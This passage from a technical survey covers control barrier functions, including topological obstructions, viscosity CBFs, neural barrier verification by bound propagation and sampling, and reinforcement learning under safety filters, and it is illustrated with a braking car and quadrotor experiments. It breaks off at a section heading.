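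On unbounded sets the choice of function matters. Mestres and Cortés consider the system

ẋ = xy + 1, ẏ = −y + u,

with the half-plane x ≥ 0 as the safe set. On the boundary ẋ is 1, so the system always moves inwards there. But the natural function h = x is not a CBF. At x = 1 and y = −100, h falls at a rate of 99 whatever the control, and at y = −1,000 it falls at 999. Since h is 1 at both states, α(1) would have to exceed every number.

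The function e^y x has the same sign as x everywhere, and it is a CBF. With u = 0, its rate of change is e^y, which is always positive. A learning method that used only the distance to the boundary would find no certificate here, even though the set is safe without any control.

Mestres and Cortés give several conditions, each sufficient for an unbounded safe set to have a CBF. One is that, under some safe policy, h never drops below a positive floor along any trajectory that starts inside the set, where the floor may depend on the starting state. Another is that the dynamics, a safe policy and a function describing the set are all polynomials. They leave open whether a more general result holds. The system ẋ = e^x sin x, with safe set {x : sin x ≥ 0}, meets none of their conditions. Every boundary point is an equilibrium, so no trajectory can leave the set, but trajectories approach the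 boundary at ever higher speeds as x increases.

Their alternative is an *extended CBF*, in which α also depends on the state's distance from the origin, so h can fall faster farther out. Any h that describes a safe set and has a nonzero gradient on the boundary is an extended CBF, including h = x for the half-plane. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses extended CBFs to cover more general sets.

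The answer also depends on whether h must be positive inside the set. Mestres and Cortés find that if h may be zero there, every safe set has a CBF, but the CBF may be of little use. In the extreme case, h is zero throughout the set and negative outside it. If the inequality has to hold only on the set, every control satisfies it, so the filter never changes the control.

Maghenem and Sanfelice describe a smooth, safe system without controls that has no continuous barrier unless the barrier may depend on time. Its trajectories circle the origin in a plane. Infinitely many of them are closed orbits, which get smaller towards the origin, and the trajectories between neighbouring orbits spiral outwards. The safe set is the origin alone, where the system stays at rest. A time-independent barrier h would have to be at least zero at the origin and negative everywhere else, and it could never decrease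 along a nearby trajectory. Because the spirals run outwards, h on each orbit must be at least as high as on the next one inside it. By continuity, h tends to its value at the origin on orbits closer and closer to it, so h is at least zero on every nearby orbit, which contradicts the requirement that it be negative there. If the barrier may depend on time, then under mild conditions a system is safe exactly when it has one. The example is extreme, since a safe set of one point has no interior.

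### Topological obstructions

In the example with two directions, no continuous policy exists because the controls are disconnected. The shape of the safe set can also rule out a continuous policy. In 1983 Roger Brockett found a condition that a system must meet for a continuous policy to make it converge to a point. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) uses advanced topology to derive similar conditions for safety. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives a simpler argument for barrier functions.

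The argument uses the *Euler characteristic*. For a shape built from points, edges, faces and higher-dimensional pieces, this is the number of points minus edges plus faces, with the signs continuing to alternate in higher dimensions. A disc can be built from one point, one edge that loops back to it and one face, so its Euler characteristic is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Stretching a shape does not change the number. A flat ring can shrink to a circle, which has one point and one edge, so its Euler characteristic is 0. A disc with two holes has an Euler characteristic of −1.

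Suppose a continuous vector field on a compact set with a smooth boundary never points out of the set. If the set's Euler characteristic is not zero, the field must be zero somewhere in the set, by the Poincaré-Hopf theorem. On a ring, whose Euler characteristic is zero, the field can circulate without being zero anywhere.

Suppose a ship always sails at the same speed but can take any heading. In a round bay of radius 1, the function h = 1 − ‖x‖² is a valid CBF, since the ship can always turn towards the middle. But no continuous rule that sets the heading from the ship's position can keep it off the shore, because the rule would need a place where the ship stands still. In a ring-shaped channel around an island, the ship can circle forever.

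De Sa and Ames turn this idea into a four-step test. F(x, u) is the velocity at state x under control u.

1. Suppose that some policy π satisfies the CBF inequality and that F(x, π(x)) is continuous.
2. Choose a continuous field of velocities Z(x) such that F(x, π(x)) − Z(x) still doesn't point out of the set anywhere on its boundary.
3. If the set is compact and its Euler characteristic is not zero, this difference is zero at some state x.
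4. At that state, the control u = π(x) gives F(x, u) = Z(x).

Checking the last equation does not require knowing the policy. If no state in the set satisfies it under any available control, no such policy exists.

Their example is ẋ = x + u in the plane, where u is any vector of length 1 and the safe set is the disc of radius 1. The drift x pushes outwards, but h = 1 − ‖x‖² is a CBF because u can point towards the centre. Looking only for a resting point would not expose a problem, since u = −x cancels the drift everywhere on the edge. De Sa and Ames choose Z(x) = x. This field points outwards, so subtracting it can't turn the velocity out of the disc. The equation in the last step becomes x + u = x, which requires u to be zero, but u has length 1. No continuous policy is safe here, because u = −x is the only safe control on the edge. This control makes one full turn as x goes once round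 the edge, and no continuous choice of directions over the whole disc can do that.

What the test rules out depends on which version of the inequality the policy satisfies. If the inequality holds only on the set, the velocity may be tangent to the boundary, and Z must not point into the set there. If it holds on a region around the set, or strictly on the set, any sufficiently small Z can be subtracted from the velocity, whatever its direction. For control-affine systems with unlimited controls, a strict CBF guarantees that a smooth policy exists, so the test can rule out the strict CBF itself and not only the policy.

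De Sa and Ames's second example is a satellite that can turn about two of its axes but not directly about the third. If Z is a rotation about the third axis, no control produces it, however slow. Therefore, no set of orientations with a smooth boundary and a nonzero Euler characteristic has a strict CBF. Nor does any such set have a CBF, defined on a region around it, that a continuous policy can satisfy.

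The satellite can still stay safe, because in this model it does not move when both controls are zero. Every set of orientations is therefore invariant, and a CBF does exist if it has to satisfy the inequality only on the set. The test rules out a continuous policy that would also bring the satellite back after a disturbance. The same limit applies to simple models of wheeled robots that can't move sideways.

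These results do not apply to discontinuous policies. The ship can stay in the bay by circling its centre, using a policy that is discontinuous only at the centre. But most neural network policies are continuous functions of the state, so the obstruction applies to them, and more training will not remove it.

### Viscosity CBFs

The usual definition also requires h to be differentiable. Reachability values often have kinks, so they are not CBFs in the strict sense. Hirsch and colleagues adapt the definition by treating kinks as the theory of Hamilton-Jacobi equations does. A continuous function h is a *viscosity CBF* if, at every state x with h(x) > 0 and for every smooth function φ that touches h from above at x,

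max over u in U of ∇φ(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Where h is differentiable, φ has the same gradient as h and the condition is the usual one. At a sharp peak, such as that of 1 − |x| at zero, φ can have any slope from −1 to 1, and the condition must hold for all of them. At a sharp minimum, such as that of |x| at zero, no smooth function can touch h from above, so the condition holds automatically.

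The maximum of two viscosity CBFs with the same α is also a viscosity CBF. If φ touches the maximum from above at some state, it also touches whichever function is larger there, so the inequality still holds. The maximum is positive on the union of the two safe sets, so this agrees with the earlier result that unions preserve control invariance. The minimum, which describes the intersection, need not be a viscosity CBF. The car that can pass a pillar on either side is a counterexample. A limit of viscosity CBFs with the same α is also a viscosity CBF if the functions converge uniformly on every bounded region.

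Hirsch and colleagues prove that, for a Lipschitz α, viscosity CBFs are exactly the continuous functions that provide the *Barrier Guarantee*. The guarantee requires that, from any state with h > 0, some control signal keeps h from falling faster than α allows. With α(h) = h, this means that for any θ below 1, some signal achieves h(t) ≥ θh(0)e^(−t) at all later times. The factor θ is included because a signal that achieves the bound with θ = 1 may not exist.

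Viscosity CBFs also turn out to be a type of value function. Choi and colleagues introduced the *control barrier value function* in 2021. For α(h) = γh and a margin g that is never negative, it is

v(x, T) = max over all control signals of (min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of e^(γt) g(x(t))).

The factor e^(γt) enlarges later margins, whereas discounting shrinks them. The margin can therefore fall without lowering v, as long as it falls no faster than e^(−γt). For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s, the ordinary safety value is 2 m. With g = d and γ = 1, the control barrier value is 11.75 m over any horizon of 1.5 seconds or more, because the distance shrinks only slightly faster than e^(−t). At 10 m and 10 m/s, the control barrier value is zero once the horizon reaches two seconds, because the car stops at the wall.

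A non-negative function is a viscosity CBF if and only if replacing g with it returns the same function for every horizon T. Hirsch and colleagues extend this result from α(h) = γh to any Lipschitz α. Distance alone does not meet this condition, because it drops from 12 to 11.75. The function d − v²/10 meets it wherever the function is positive, because full braking keeps its value constant. Any continuous safety value function meets the condition for every α, so reachability value functions now count as barriers even where they are not differentiable.

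Hirsch and colleagues also write that no ordinary CBF can certify the open unit square. This is correct if the CBF's gradient must be nonzero on the boundary, because the boundary then can't have corners. But their definition doesn't include that condition. For a vehicle that can stand still, the function that equals (sin πx · sin πy)² inside the square and zero outside it is an ordinary CBF.

Viscosity CBFs do not resolve the other difficulties. Every ordinary CBF is also a viscosity CBF, so the point with two directions and the disc are counterexamples to both definitions. The Barrier Guarantee covers only states with h > 0, and it provides a control signal from each starting state, not a continuous policy. The obstructions of de Sa and Ames therefore still apply. The function h = x is still invalid in the half-plane because the two definitions agree for differentiable functions. The gradient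 of h does not exist at a kink, so a filter based on the quadratic program needs an additional rule there.

Using a control barrier function (CBF) also requires finding one. Hirsch and colleagues expect that if a control barrier value function converges as the horizon T grows, its limit will be a viscosity CBF for the largest control invariant set within the constraints, but they leave a precise proof to future work.

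## Whether a learned safe set can be verified

A trained network is only a candidate barrier until someone has shown that it satisfies the barrier conditions at every state. Low training loss does not show this, because training minimises an average penalty over sampled states, and a small region of states that violate the conditions barely changes the average.

Suppose the training samples for the braking car cover distances up to 50 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. The network matches the true boundary d = v²/10 except at speeds between 9.95 and 10.05 m/s, where it puts the boundary 10 cm too close to the wall. This misclassified patch makes up 1/100,000 of the sampled region, so 100,000 random samples all miss it with a probability of about 37%, and the training loss can then be zero. But a driver who coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s always enters the patch, because a switching filter starts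 braking only at the learned boundary. The car is then 9.9 m from the wall and hits it at 1 m/s, even under full braking. The car can reach the patch from any greater distance at that speed, so the filter no longer guarantees safety from those states either.

### The formula and the training loop

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state what a verifier has to prove about a learned h:

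- for every x in the constraint set, h(x) < 0 or max over u in U of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0;
- for every x in the failure set, h(x) < 0.

The barrier inequality has to hold only where h is non-negative, because the network already labels all other states unsafe. For control-affine dynamics, the maximum over u in that inequality lies at a corner of the control limits, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. For the car, the verifier therefore only has to compare no braking with full braking.

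A verifier can return a proof, return a state that violates the formula, or time out. *Counterexample-guided* training, which Chang and colleagues used for Lyapunov functions, adds the violating states to the training data and retrains until the verifier finds a proof.

The guarantee comes entirely from the final proof, so it holds however the network was trained. But the process may never reach a proof, because retraining changes h everywhere, and fixing it at one state can break it at another. A network too small to represent any valid barrier will fail verification in every round.

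Verification is usually the slow step, so Li and colleagues recommend trying fast checks first. Their pipeline first runs many gradient searches for a violation, since one counterexample is enough to show that the set fails verification. If the searches find nothing, it computes a rough bound over the whole region. It starts the slower process of splitting the region into pieces only if that bound is inconclusive.

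*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the loop between training and verification. Its loss is computed over whole sets of states instead of single samples, and it overestimates the worst violation in each set. A loss of zero therefore proves that the barrier is valid, unlike in ordinary training. A valid barrier can still have a positive loss if the overestimates are too loose.

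### Satisfiability solvers

A *satisfiability solver* searches for values of the state variables that make the formula false, and either returns such values or proves there are none. For polynomial dynamics and a piecewise linear network, a solver such as Z3 can in principle always do one or the other. The solver dReal also handles sines and exponentials. Its proofs are sound, but it works with a small numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may not be real.

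These solvers accept almost any formula, but they become very slow as networks grow. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the solvers' limited ability to run in parallel on graphics processors.

### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the state space into regions, and in each region it is a linear function, h(x) = w · x + b. Its gradient there is the constant vector w. For a system with a fixed policy, Nagumo's condition then becomes

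w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in the region.

Verification is difficult at the corners, where several regions meet and h has no gradient. An exact method from 2023 examined every combination of regions that meet at a corner, which is 1,023 combinations for ten regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each region separately, including its edges, is enough, so ten regions need at most ten checks. The condition is also necessary, so a single violation proves that the set is not invariant.

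The algorithm takes one state with positive h and one with negative h, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a region on the boundary. It then moves to neighbouring regions that the boundary also crosses, until no new ones remain. In each region, an optimiser looks for the lowest value of w · f(x). A negative value disproves the barrier. If the optimiser finds none and the dynamics are nonlinear, dReal has to confirm the result, because the optimiser may have missed the true minimum.

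Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems without control inputs and reached a verdict on all of them. The 2023 method verified only five, all on the two-variable system, and ran out of memory on six. Both methods finished on the other 18 networks, and the 2023 method was slightly faster on one and slower on 17. The table shows the largest two-layer network for each system.

| System | State variables | Neurons per layer | Ren and colleagues | 2023 method |
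|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96, 96 | 13 minutes | 27 minutes, no verdict |
| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours | Out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours | Out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours | Out of memory |

Verifying a 24-neuron network for a system with six state variables took about 40 times as long as verifying a 192-neuron network for a system with two. Verification time depends mainly on the number of boundary regions, which training can reduce. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) adds a training penalty that favours networks with fewer of these regions, and reports much faster verification without a loss in barrier quality.

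### Linear bounds and refinement

*Linear bound propagation* is faster than exact verification but less precise. It bounds each nonlinear step of a computation above and below by linear functions. For example, if the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 1). Combining such bounds through all the layers gives a linear function that lies below the quantity being checked everywhere in a box of states. The minimum of this function over the box is at a corner and takes almost no time to compute. If the minimum is positive, every state in the box passes. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, because linear bounds are tighter over shorter intervals. α,β-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

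In continuous time, the barrier inequality also contains the gradient of h, which ordinary bound propagation does not cover. To bound it, Vertovec and colleagues use the chain rule to write the gradient as a product of matrices, one per layer. Each matrix is the layer's fixed weights multiplied by its activation functions' slopes, which vary with the state. The method bounds each slope between two lines, then multiplies the layers together from the output back to the input.

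Multiplying two uncertain quantities needs one more step, the *McCormick relaxation*. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between −1 and 3, then (a − 1)(b + 1) cannot be negative. Expanding this gives

ab ≥ b − a + 1,

a linear lower bound on the product. It is exact at a = 1, but at a = 2 and b = 3 it gives 2 when the true product is 6. This looseness builds up over the layers and shrinks as the regions get smaller.

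The method also replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error, and uses the McCormick relaxation again to bound the product of the dynamics and the gradient. The result is a linear inequality that implies the original one. Reversing all the bounds gives a similar inequality that proves a region contains a violation. If neither inequality is conclusive, the method splits the region along its longest edge. The regions are triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, because the barrier inequality couples several variables and boxes fit it poorly.

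The tests covered six systems with two to four state variables, including a cart with a pole and a drone avoiding an obstacle. All the networks used the smooth tanh activation, and dReal received the same networks. The table has one row per system.

| Neurons per layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
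| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | No result given |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | No result given |

Bound propagation verified all six networks on an old consumer graphics card. dReal finished only two of them, and bound propagation was over 300 times faster on both. The slowest network to verify took 36 minutes although it was no larger than the fastest, so network size is no longer the main obstacle. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their method with the exact ReLU checks, which cannot handle tanh.

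The number of state variables remains an obstacle. Halving a region along every variable produces 4 pieces for the car but 4,096 for a drone with twelve variables, and one round of halving is seldom enough. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on higher derivatives to speed up this kind of verification, but notes that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables and can become prohibitive.

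### Certifying a value function by sampling

Learned reachability values often describe systems with more variables than these verifiers can handle. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test them by simulation instead. They draw N independent random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and count the runs that fail. If there are k failures, choose ε so that

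Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With confidence of at least 1 − β, the share of the set that is unsafe is then at most ε.

If no samples fail, the condition is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For 10,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives ε ≈ 0.14%. If more than 0.14% of the states were unsafe, the chance of all 10,000 samples passing would be less than one in a million. A major advantage of the method is that the formula does not depend on the number of state variables. Reducing ε to 0.01% takes about 138,000 samples, whether the system has two variables or two hundred.

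Allowing some failures can enlarge the certified set considerably. For three vehicles avoiding each other, a problem with nine state variables, Lin and Bansal certified 81% of the state space as 99.974% safe, whereas an earlier method that tolerated no failures certified 56% as 99.999% safe. They also prove that this test and the usual form of conformal calibration give the same bound.

### Why a small violating share is not invariance

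The bound applies to states drawn at random from the set, but a filter often holds the machine at the boundary, where errors matter most.

Suppose the learned set for the car, again with distances up to 50 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, extends 5 mm too far towards the wall at every speed. The unsafe strip makes up about 0.014% of the set, and a test of 10,000 random samples has about a one in four chance of missing it. But a filter that changes a careless driver's commands as little as possible brings the car almost exactly to the learned boundary, so the car hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s at every such stop, even though the strip is a tiny fraction of the set.

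The test also uses the learned safety policy from the start of each run, over a fixed horizon. It does not check whether the run stays inside the learned set, so a system can pass even if the set is not invariant.

By contrast, the cell-by-cell bounds of Tabbara and colleagues hold at every state. The method uses a Lipschitz constant to limit where each action can lead. For example, if a cell extends 0.05 from its centre in each variable and one time step can stretch differences by a factor of at most 1.1, all the next states lie within 0.055 of the centre's next state. The method computes the lower bound from the worst cell that this range touches and the upper bound from the best. In an avoidance problem, if a cell's lower bound is positive, the resulting policy keeps at least that safety margin forever from every state in the cell. If there are finitely many controls, an upper bound of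 zero or less proves that failure is unavoidable.

Computing these bounds takes a lot of time and memory. On systems with two to four variables, the method classified 88.0% to 97.7% of the volume in at most 32 minutes for a problem of reaching a target safely. On a five-variable bicycle model, it ran out of memory on an 18 GB laptop during the ninth round of splitting. After eight rounds it had classified 11.5% of the volume, leaving the rest without a guarantee either way.

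### Two replies to the scaling problem

An engineer may need to verify only a smaller set inside the learned one, such as the states with h ≥ c for some positive c. This helps when the inequality holds with a margin on the smaller set's boundary. The car's maximal safe set has no such margin because full braking only keeps d − v²/10 constant, so the slightest error in the wrong direction breaks the inequality there. In the cautious set d ≥ v²/5, full braking raises the barrier, so a network can be noticeably wrong and still pass. The verifier can then use looser bounds and fewer regions. Vertovec and colleagues likewise found that most of the splitting occurred where h or the margin in the inequality was close to zero.

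However, the smaller set needs its own proof. At h = c, the original inequality still allows h to fall at a rate of αc, so the system may leave the smaller set while remaining in the larger one. The verifier has to check the stricter condition ḣ ≥ −α(h − c). Shrinking the set also removes more of its volume when there are more variables. A set that keeps 80% of the width in each of twelve variables keeps only 7% of the volume. Sometimes no useful set is left. For a rocket landing between no-go zones, a problem with six state variables, Lin and Bansal found no level of the learned value that met their 99.99% requirement. After they retrained the network on simulated outcomes, 19% of the state space met the requirement.

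The other response is to accept statistical evidence, which is reasonable if the samples resemble the conditions the machine will face. An engineer could run the complete system, with its real controller and filter, from realistic starting states. The same formula then bounds the share of runs that fail, a more relevant measure than a share of states. But the result holds only for that controller. Retraining it changes which states the filter encounters, so the engineer has to repeat the test, whereas an invariance proof covers any controller. For a system with twelve variables and no special structure, sampling may still be the only practical option.

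Some large systems have structure that makes verification easier. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) verifies barriers for *monotone* systems, in which a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. The braking car is monotone if "larger" means faster and closer to the wall. If it can stop from 10 m away at 10 m/s, it can also stop from anywhere further away at a lower speed, so checking the worst corner of a cell covers the whole cell. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries grows linearly with the number of variables. The paper reports formal proofs for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

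The failure set must fit the same ordering, so if a state is a failure, every larger state must be one too. A wall at the end of a road meets this condition, but a pillar that the car can pass on either side does not, because moving further right is dangerous at first and then safe again.

### What every proof still assumes

All of these results depend on a model of the system. Vertovec and colleagues and Ren and colleagues take the dynamics as given, Tabbara and colleagues also need correct Lipschitz constants, and Alavi and colleagues assume that their simulator matches the real system. Lin and Bansal's statistical bound also depends on the simulated dynamics. Even a correct proof for braking on a dry road does not cover the wet road described earlier. An engineer can add braking strength to the formula as a variable and verify the whole range of strengths, as Li and colleagues do for disturbances,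 but every added variable makes verification harder.

The proofs also assume that the filter's state measurement is exact. If the speedometer shows 9.8 m/s when the car is moving at 10 m/s, the filter puts the boundary at 9.6 m instead of 10 m, and the car hits the wall at about 2 m/s. Bounded measurement errors can enter the formula in the same way as disturbances. For a network that reads camera images, the verifier would also need a model of the image that each state produces.

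A verifier checks h against the failure set it is given, so it cannot detect a hazard missing from that set, such as a bollard in front of the wall. When a classifier defines failure, as with the spilled sweets, the proof treats any spill the classifier misses as safe.

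## Whether to seek the largest safe set

Engineers disagree about whether finding the largest safe set is worth the extra effort. A smaller set, such as the cautious set d ≥ v²/5 for the braking car, is often easier to verify because it leaves room for errors in the learned function.

Suppose a driver 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s wants to stop at the wall as soon as possible. With a filter based on the maximal set, the car can coast for one second and then brake for two. With the cautious set, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² from the start, which takes four seconds. In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Tonkens and Herbert (2022) found a similar difference in simulated cruise control. Their first safe set ignored friction, which helps a car slow down. After they enlarged the set to account for friction, the car could hold its desired speed of 24 m/s for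 longer as it approached a slower vehicle.

The argument for a smaller set is that it can remain safe when the model is wrong. On the wet road described earlier, where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the supposed maximal set is no longer safe, but the cautious set remains control invariant because it requires braking at only 2.5 m/s².

One reply is to include the error in the model. If braking may be anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the largest robust set is d ≥ v²/8, and shrinking it further gives up performance without protecting against any error in that range. But the true braking may fall outside the range. If worn tyres reduced it to 3 m/s², the cautious set would still be safe but the robust set would not.

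### Training behind a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a good enough safety filter does not reduce a policy's performance in the long run, which answers the common objection that filters hold back a policy that is still learning. The paper's *perfect filter* passes every action that is certain to keep the system in the maximal safe set, and replaces every other action with one that does. The learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, so its reward depends on the action the system actually carries out.

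The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the maximal safe set, that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded and discounted. Under these assumptions, it has three conclusions. The system never leaves the safe set during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, as long as its other requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. A policy within ε of the best reward possible with the filter is also within ε of the best reward any safe policy can achieve, as long as the same filter stays in use.

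The proof uses the fact that a perfect filter can output exactly the safe actions at each state, because it leaves safe actions alone and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. For the car at 10.5 m and 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, the safe actions are decelerations from about 2.5 to 5 m/s². This whole range stays available whether the filter replaces weaker braking with 2.5 or 5 m/s². Choosing the best action to propose to the filter therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action directly. The two problems have the same recursion for the optimal reward, and it has only one solution because discounting makes it a contraction.

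The filter has to stay on after training. A policy trained with it may propose no braking near the wall, because the filter always supplied the braking. The theorem does not cover how quickly the policy learns. If unbounded noise leaves no state that is safe forever, the maximal safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, with five training runs per method. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square of walls. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy and accepted an action only if the car could then come almost to a stop. It had no violations in any run. Another filter relied on a learned safety value. It had some violations, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation and an ordinary algorithm (SAC) whose training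 episodes ended at a violation, neither of which used a filter. Both filters led to final rewards at least as high as those of the two unfiltered methods. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter gave a clearly higher reward than all the other methods and the fastest learning, probably because it blocked the many fast approaches that would have ended at a wall.

Filtering did not hurt compared with two common methods, but these results cannot show how close the policies came to the best safe reward, because nobody knows what that is for these tasks. The violation count covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The fallback policy needed another two million simulated steps, although an engineer can reuse it for other tasks with the same car and obstacles.

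### When the filter's set is too small or wrong

The same argument works for a smaller control invariant set, if the filter allows exactly the actions that keep the system in that set and training starts there. Learning then finds the best policy that stays in the smaller set. The theorem does not bound the reward lost, and the loss need not be proportional to the volume left out. A driver who always brakes gently loses nothing with the cautious set. But if the only route to a goal runs through a narrow gap that the smaller set excludes, the policy cannot reach the goal, even if the gap is a tiny share of the safe states.

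If the set contains states from which failure is unavoidable, safety during training is no longer guaranteed, as happened with the value-based filter. Reward can make failure more likely, because a policy that gets more reward for arriving sooner will brake as late as the filter allows and so run into any errors at the set's boundary.

A learned set can also look better than it is because it is too large. In *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) trained barriers for two simulated quadrotors, one with four state variables and one with six. They then corrected each barrier on a grid in two ways, by updating the whole grid and by updating only the cells near the boundary that needed it, which they call patching. The table shows how often the quadrotor broke a limit when each barrier filtered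 a neural network controller or a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR).

| System | Barrier | Grid labelled safe | Unsafe runs, neural controller | Unsafe runs, LQR | Cell updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables | Learned | 31.5% | 66.1% | 52.7% | – |
| 4 variables | Whole grid corrected | 21.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 95 million |
| 4 variables | Patched | 22.7% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 7.3 million |
| 6 variables | Learned | 4.2% | 2.3% | 57.3% | – |
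| 6 variables | Whole grid corrected | 2.8% | 6.1% | 16.2% | 1.6 billion |
| 6 variables | Patched | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 16 million |

With four variables, the learned set was almost 50% larger than the corrected ones, and the quadrotor broke a limit in more than half the runs. With six, the learned barrier seemed acceptable with one controller but failed in most runs with the other, so a test with a single controller can miss a bad set. Some failures remained after correction, which Tonkens and colleagues attribute to the coarse grids. Compared with correcting the whole grid, patching the six-variable barrier took a hundredth of the updates and gave a larger set with fewer failures, though this advantage might disappear on a finer grid.

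### Refining a barrier while the robot moves

Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, run both kinds of correction during operation. Instead of starting from the safety margin ℓ, their refinement method starts from any candidate h that is nowhere above ℓ, and repeatedly applies

h_new(x) = min{ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ × (max over u of min over w of ∇h(x) · f(x, u, w))},

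where w is the disturbance and Δ is a short time step. The value can rise as well as fall, so the safe set can grow. If the updates converge, the result is a control invariant set inside the constraint set. Patching applies only the decreases, so it finds the largest control invariant set within the candidate's own safe set.

For the braking car, a candidate that requires a one-second gap, h = d − v, is not control invariant. At 10 m/s, patching raises the required distance from 10 m to 12.5 m, the shortest distance from which the car can stop while keeping the one-second gap. Refinement drops the gap requirement and ends at the maximal safe set, d ≥ v²/10.

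Refinement may add unsafe states to the set before it finishes. A more careful version first shrinks the set until it is control invariant, and only then expands it. Tonkens and colleagues prove that this version never increases the number of unsafe states labelled safe, provided the environment doesn't change. But if a new obstacle appears, the robot may already be in a state that has just become unsafe, and neither method can then guarantee that it escapes.

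In the hardware tests, a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card updated the values two to five times a second, while the filter ran 50 times a second. In one test, a quadcopter flew towards a goal with a second obstacle hidden behind the first. It avoided the hidden obstacle in all ten trials with updates, with the values settling again in under two seconds, and collided in all ten trials without updates. When a fan blew across a narrow passage, the quadcopter got through in nine of ten trials with updates and in none without. In that test, the safe set began as a small region around the starting point and grew as the quadcopter flew. Tonkens and colleagues plot this growth but do not measure it.

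These trials compared the method with the same method using an outdated map, so they show that updating helps, but not that this way of updating is better than others. Tests on a simulated ground robot give some evidence on how different ways of updating compare. Solving the reachability problem from scratch was too slow, and the robot collided. Patching on an ordinary processor kept the robot safe in nine of ten runs, while refinement needed a graphics card to run fast enough. All these systems had at most four state variables, known dynamics and simulated obstacle sensing.

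### Training against an opponent

For larger systems, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, aim for the largest robust set without a grid. They start from the safety value V against the worst disturbance and define

Q(x, u, w) = min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}.

The filter picks the control closest to the proposed one for which

min over w of Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x)),

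where β is a class-K function with β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, V may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. The safest control never lets V fall, whatever the disturbance does, so the filter has a solution at every state in the maximal robust set. It therefore combines the largest set with the gradual intervention of a barrier and, like the state-action barriers described earlier, needs no model of the dynamics.

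Three networks learn these quantities in a simulator. One estimates Q, one chooses controls to raise it, and an opponent receives each control and chooses a disturbance to lower it. The filter may choose controls that this opponent did not encounter in training, so Oh and colleagues train another opponent against controllers saved from many stages of several training runs. The guarantee for the exact V does not apply to the networks, and even with an exact Q, a trained opponent may fail to find the worst disturbance.

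Oh and colleagues first tested the method on a pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright despite a bounded sideways force. They compared the learned barrier with two hand-made ones. The formulas for the hand-made barriers give safe sets with areas, in radians times radians per second, of about 0.45 for one from earlier work and 3.2 for one designed for this motor's limits. The true set has an area of about 13, and the learned set nearly fills it in their plot, which makes it about four times the size of the better hand-made set. All three filters kept the pendulum within its limits in 20 runs per method, starting near the edge of each set and facing the worst disturbance the team could compute. The learned filter's advantage was therefore its larger safe set, though a grid solver can also find the true set for a system this small.

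The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which an opponent could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed up in 16% without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the new filter. The switching filter also used adversarially trained networks. Oh and colleagues blame its failures on intervening at the last moment, when a small error in the learned value is enough to cause a fall. If so, when the filter intervened mattered more here than the size of the set. With no falls in 50 runs, the failure rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence, for that opponent and walking controller. The paper reports no training time.

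### When the other variables run away

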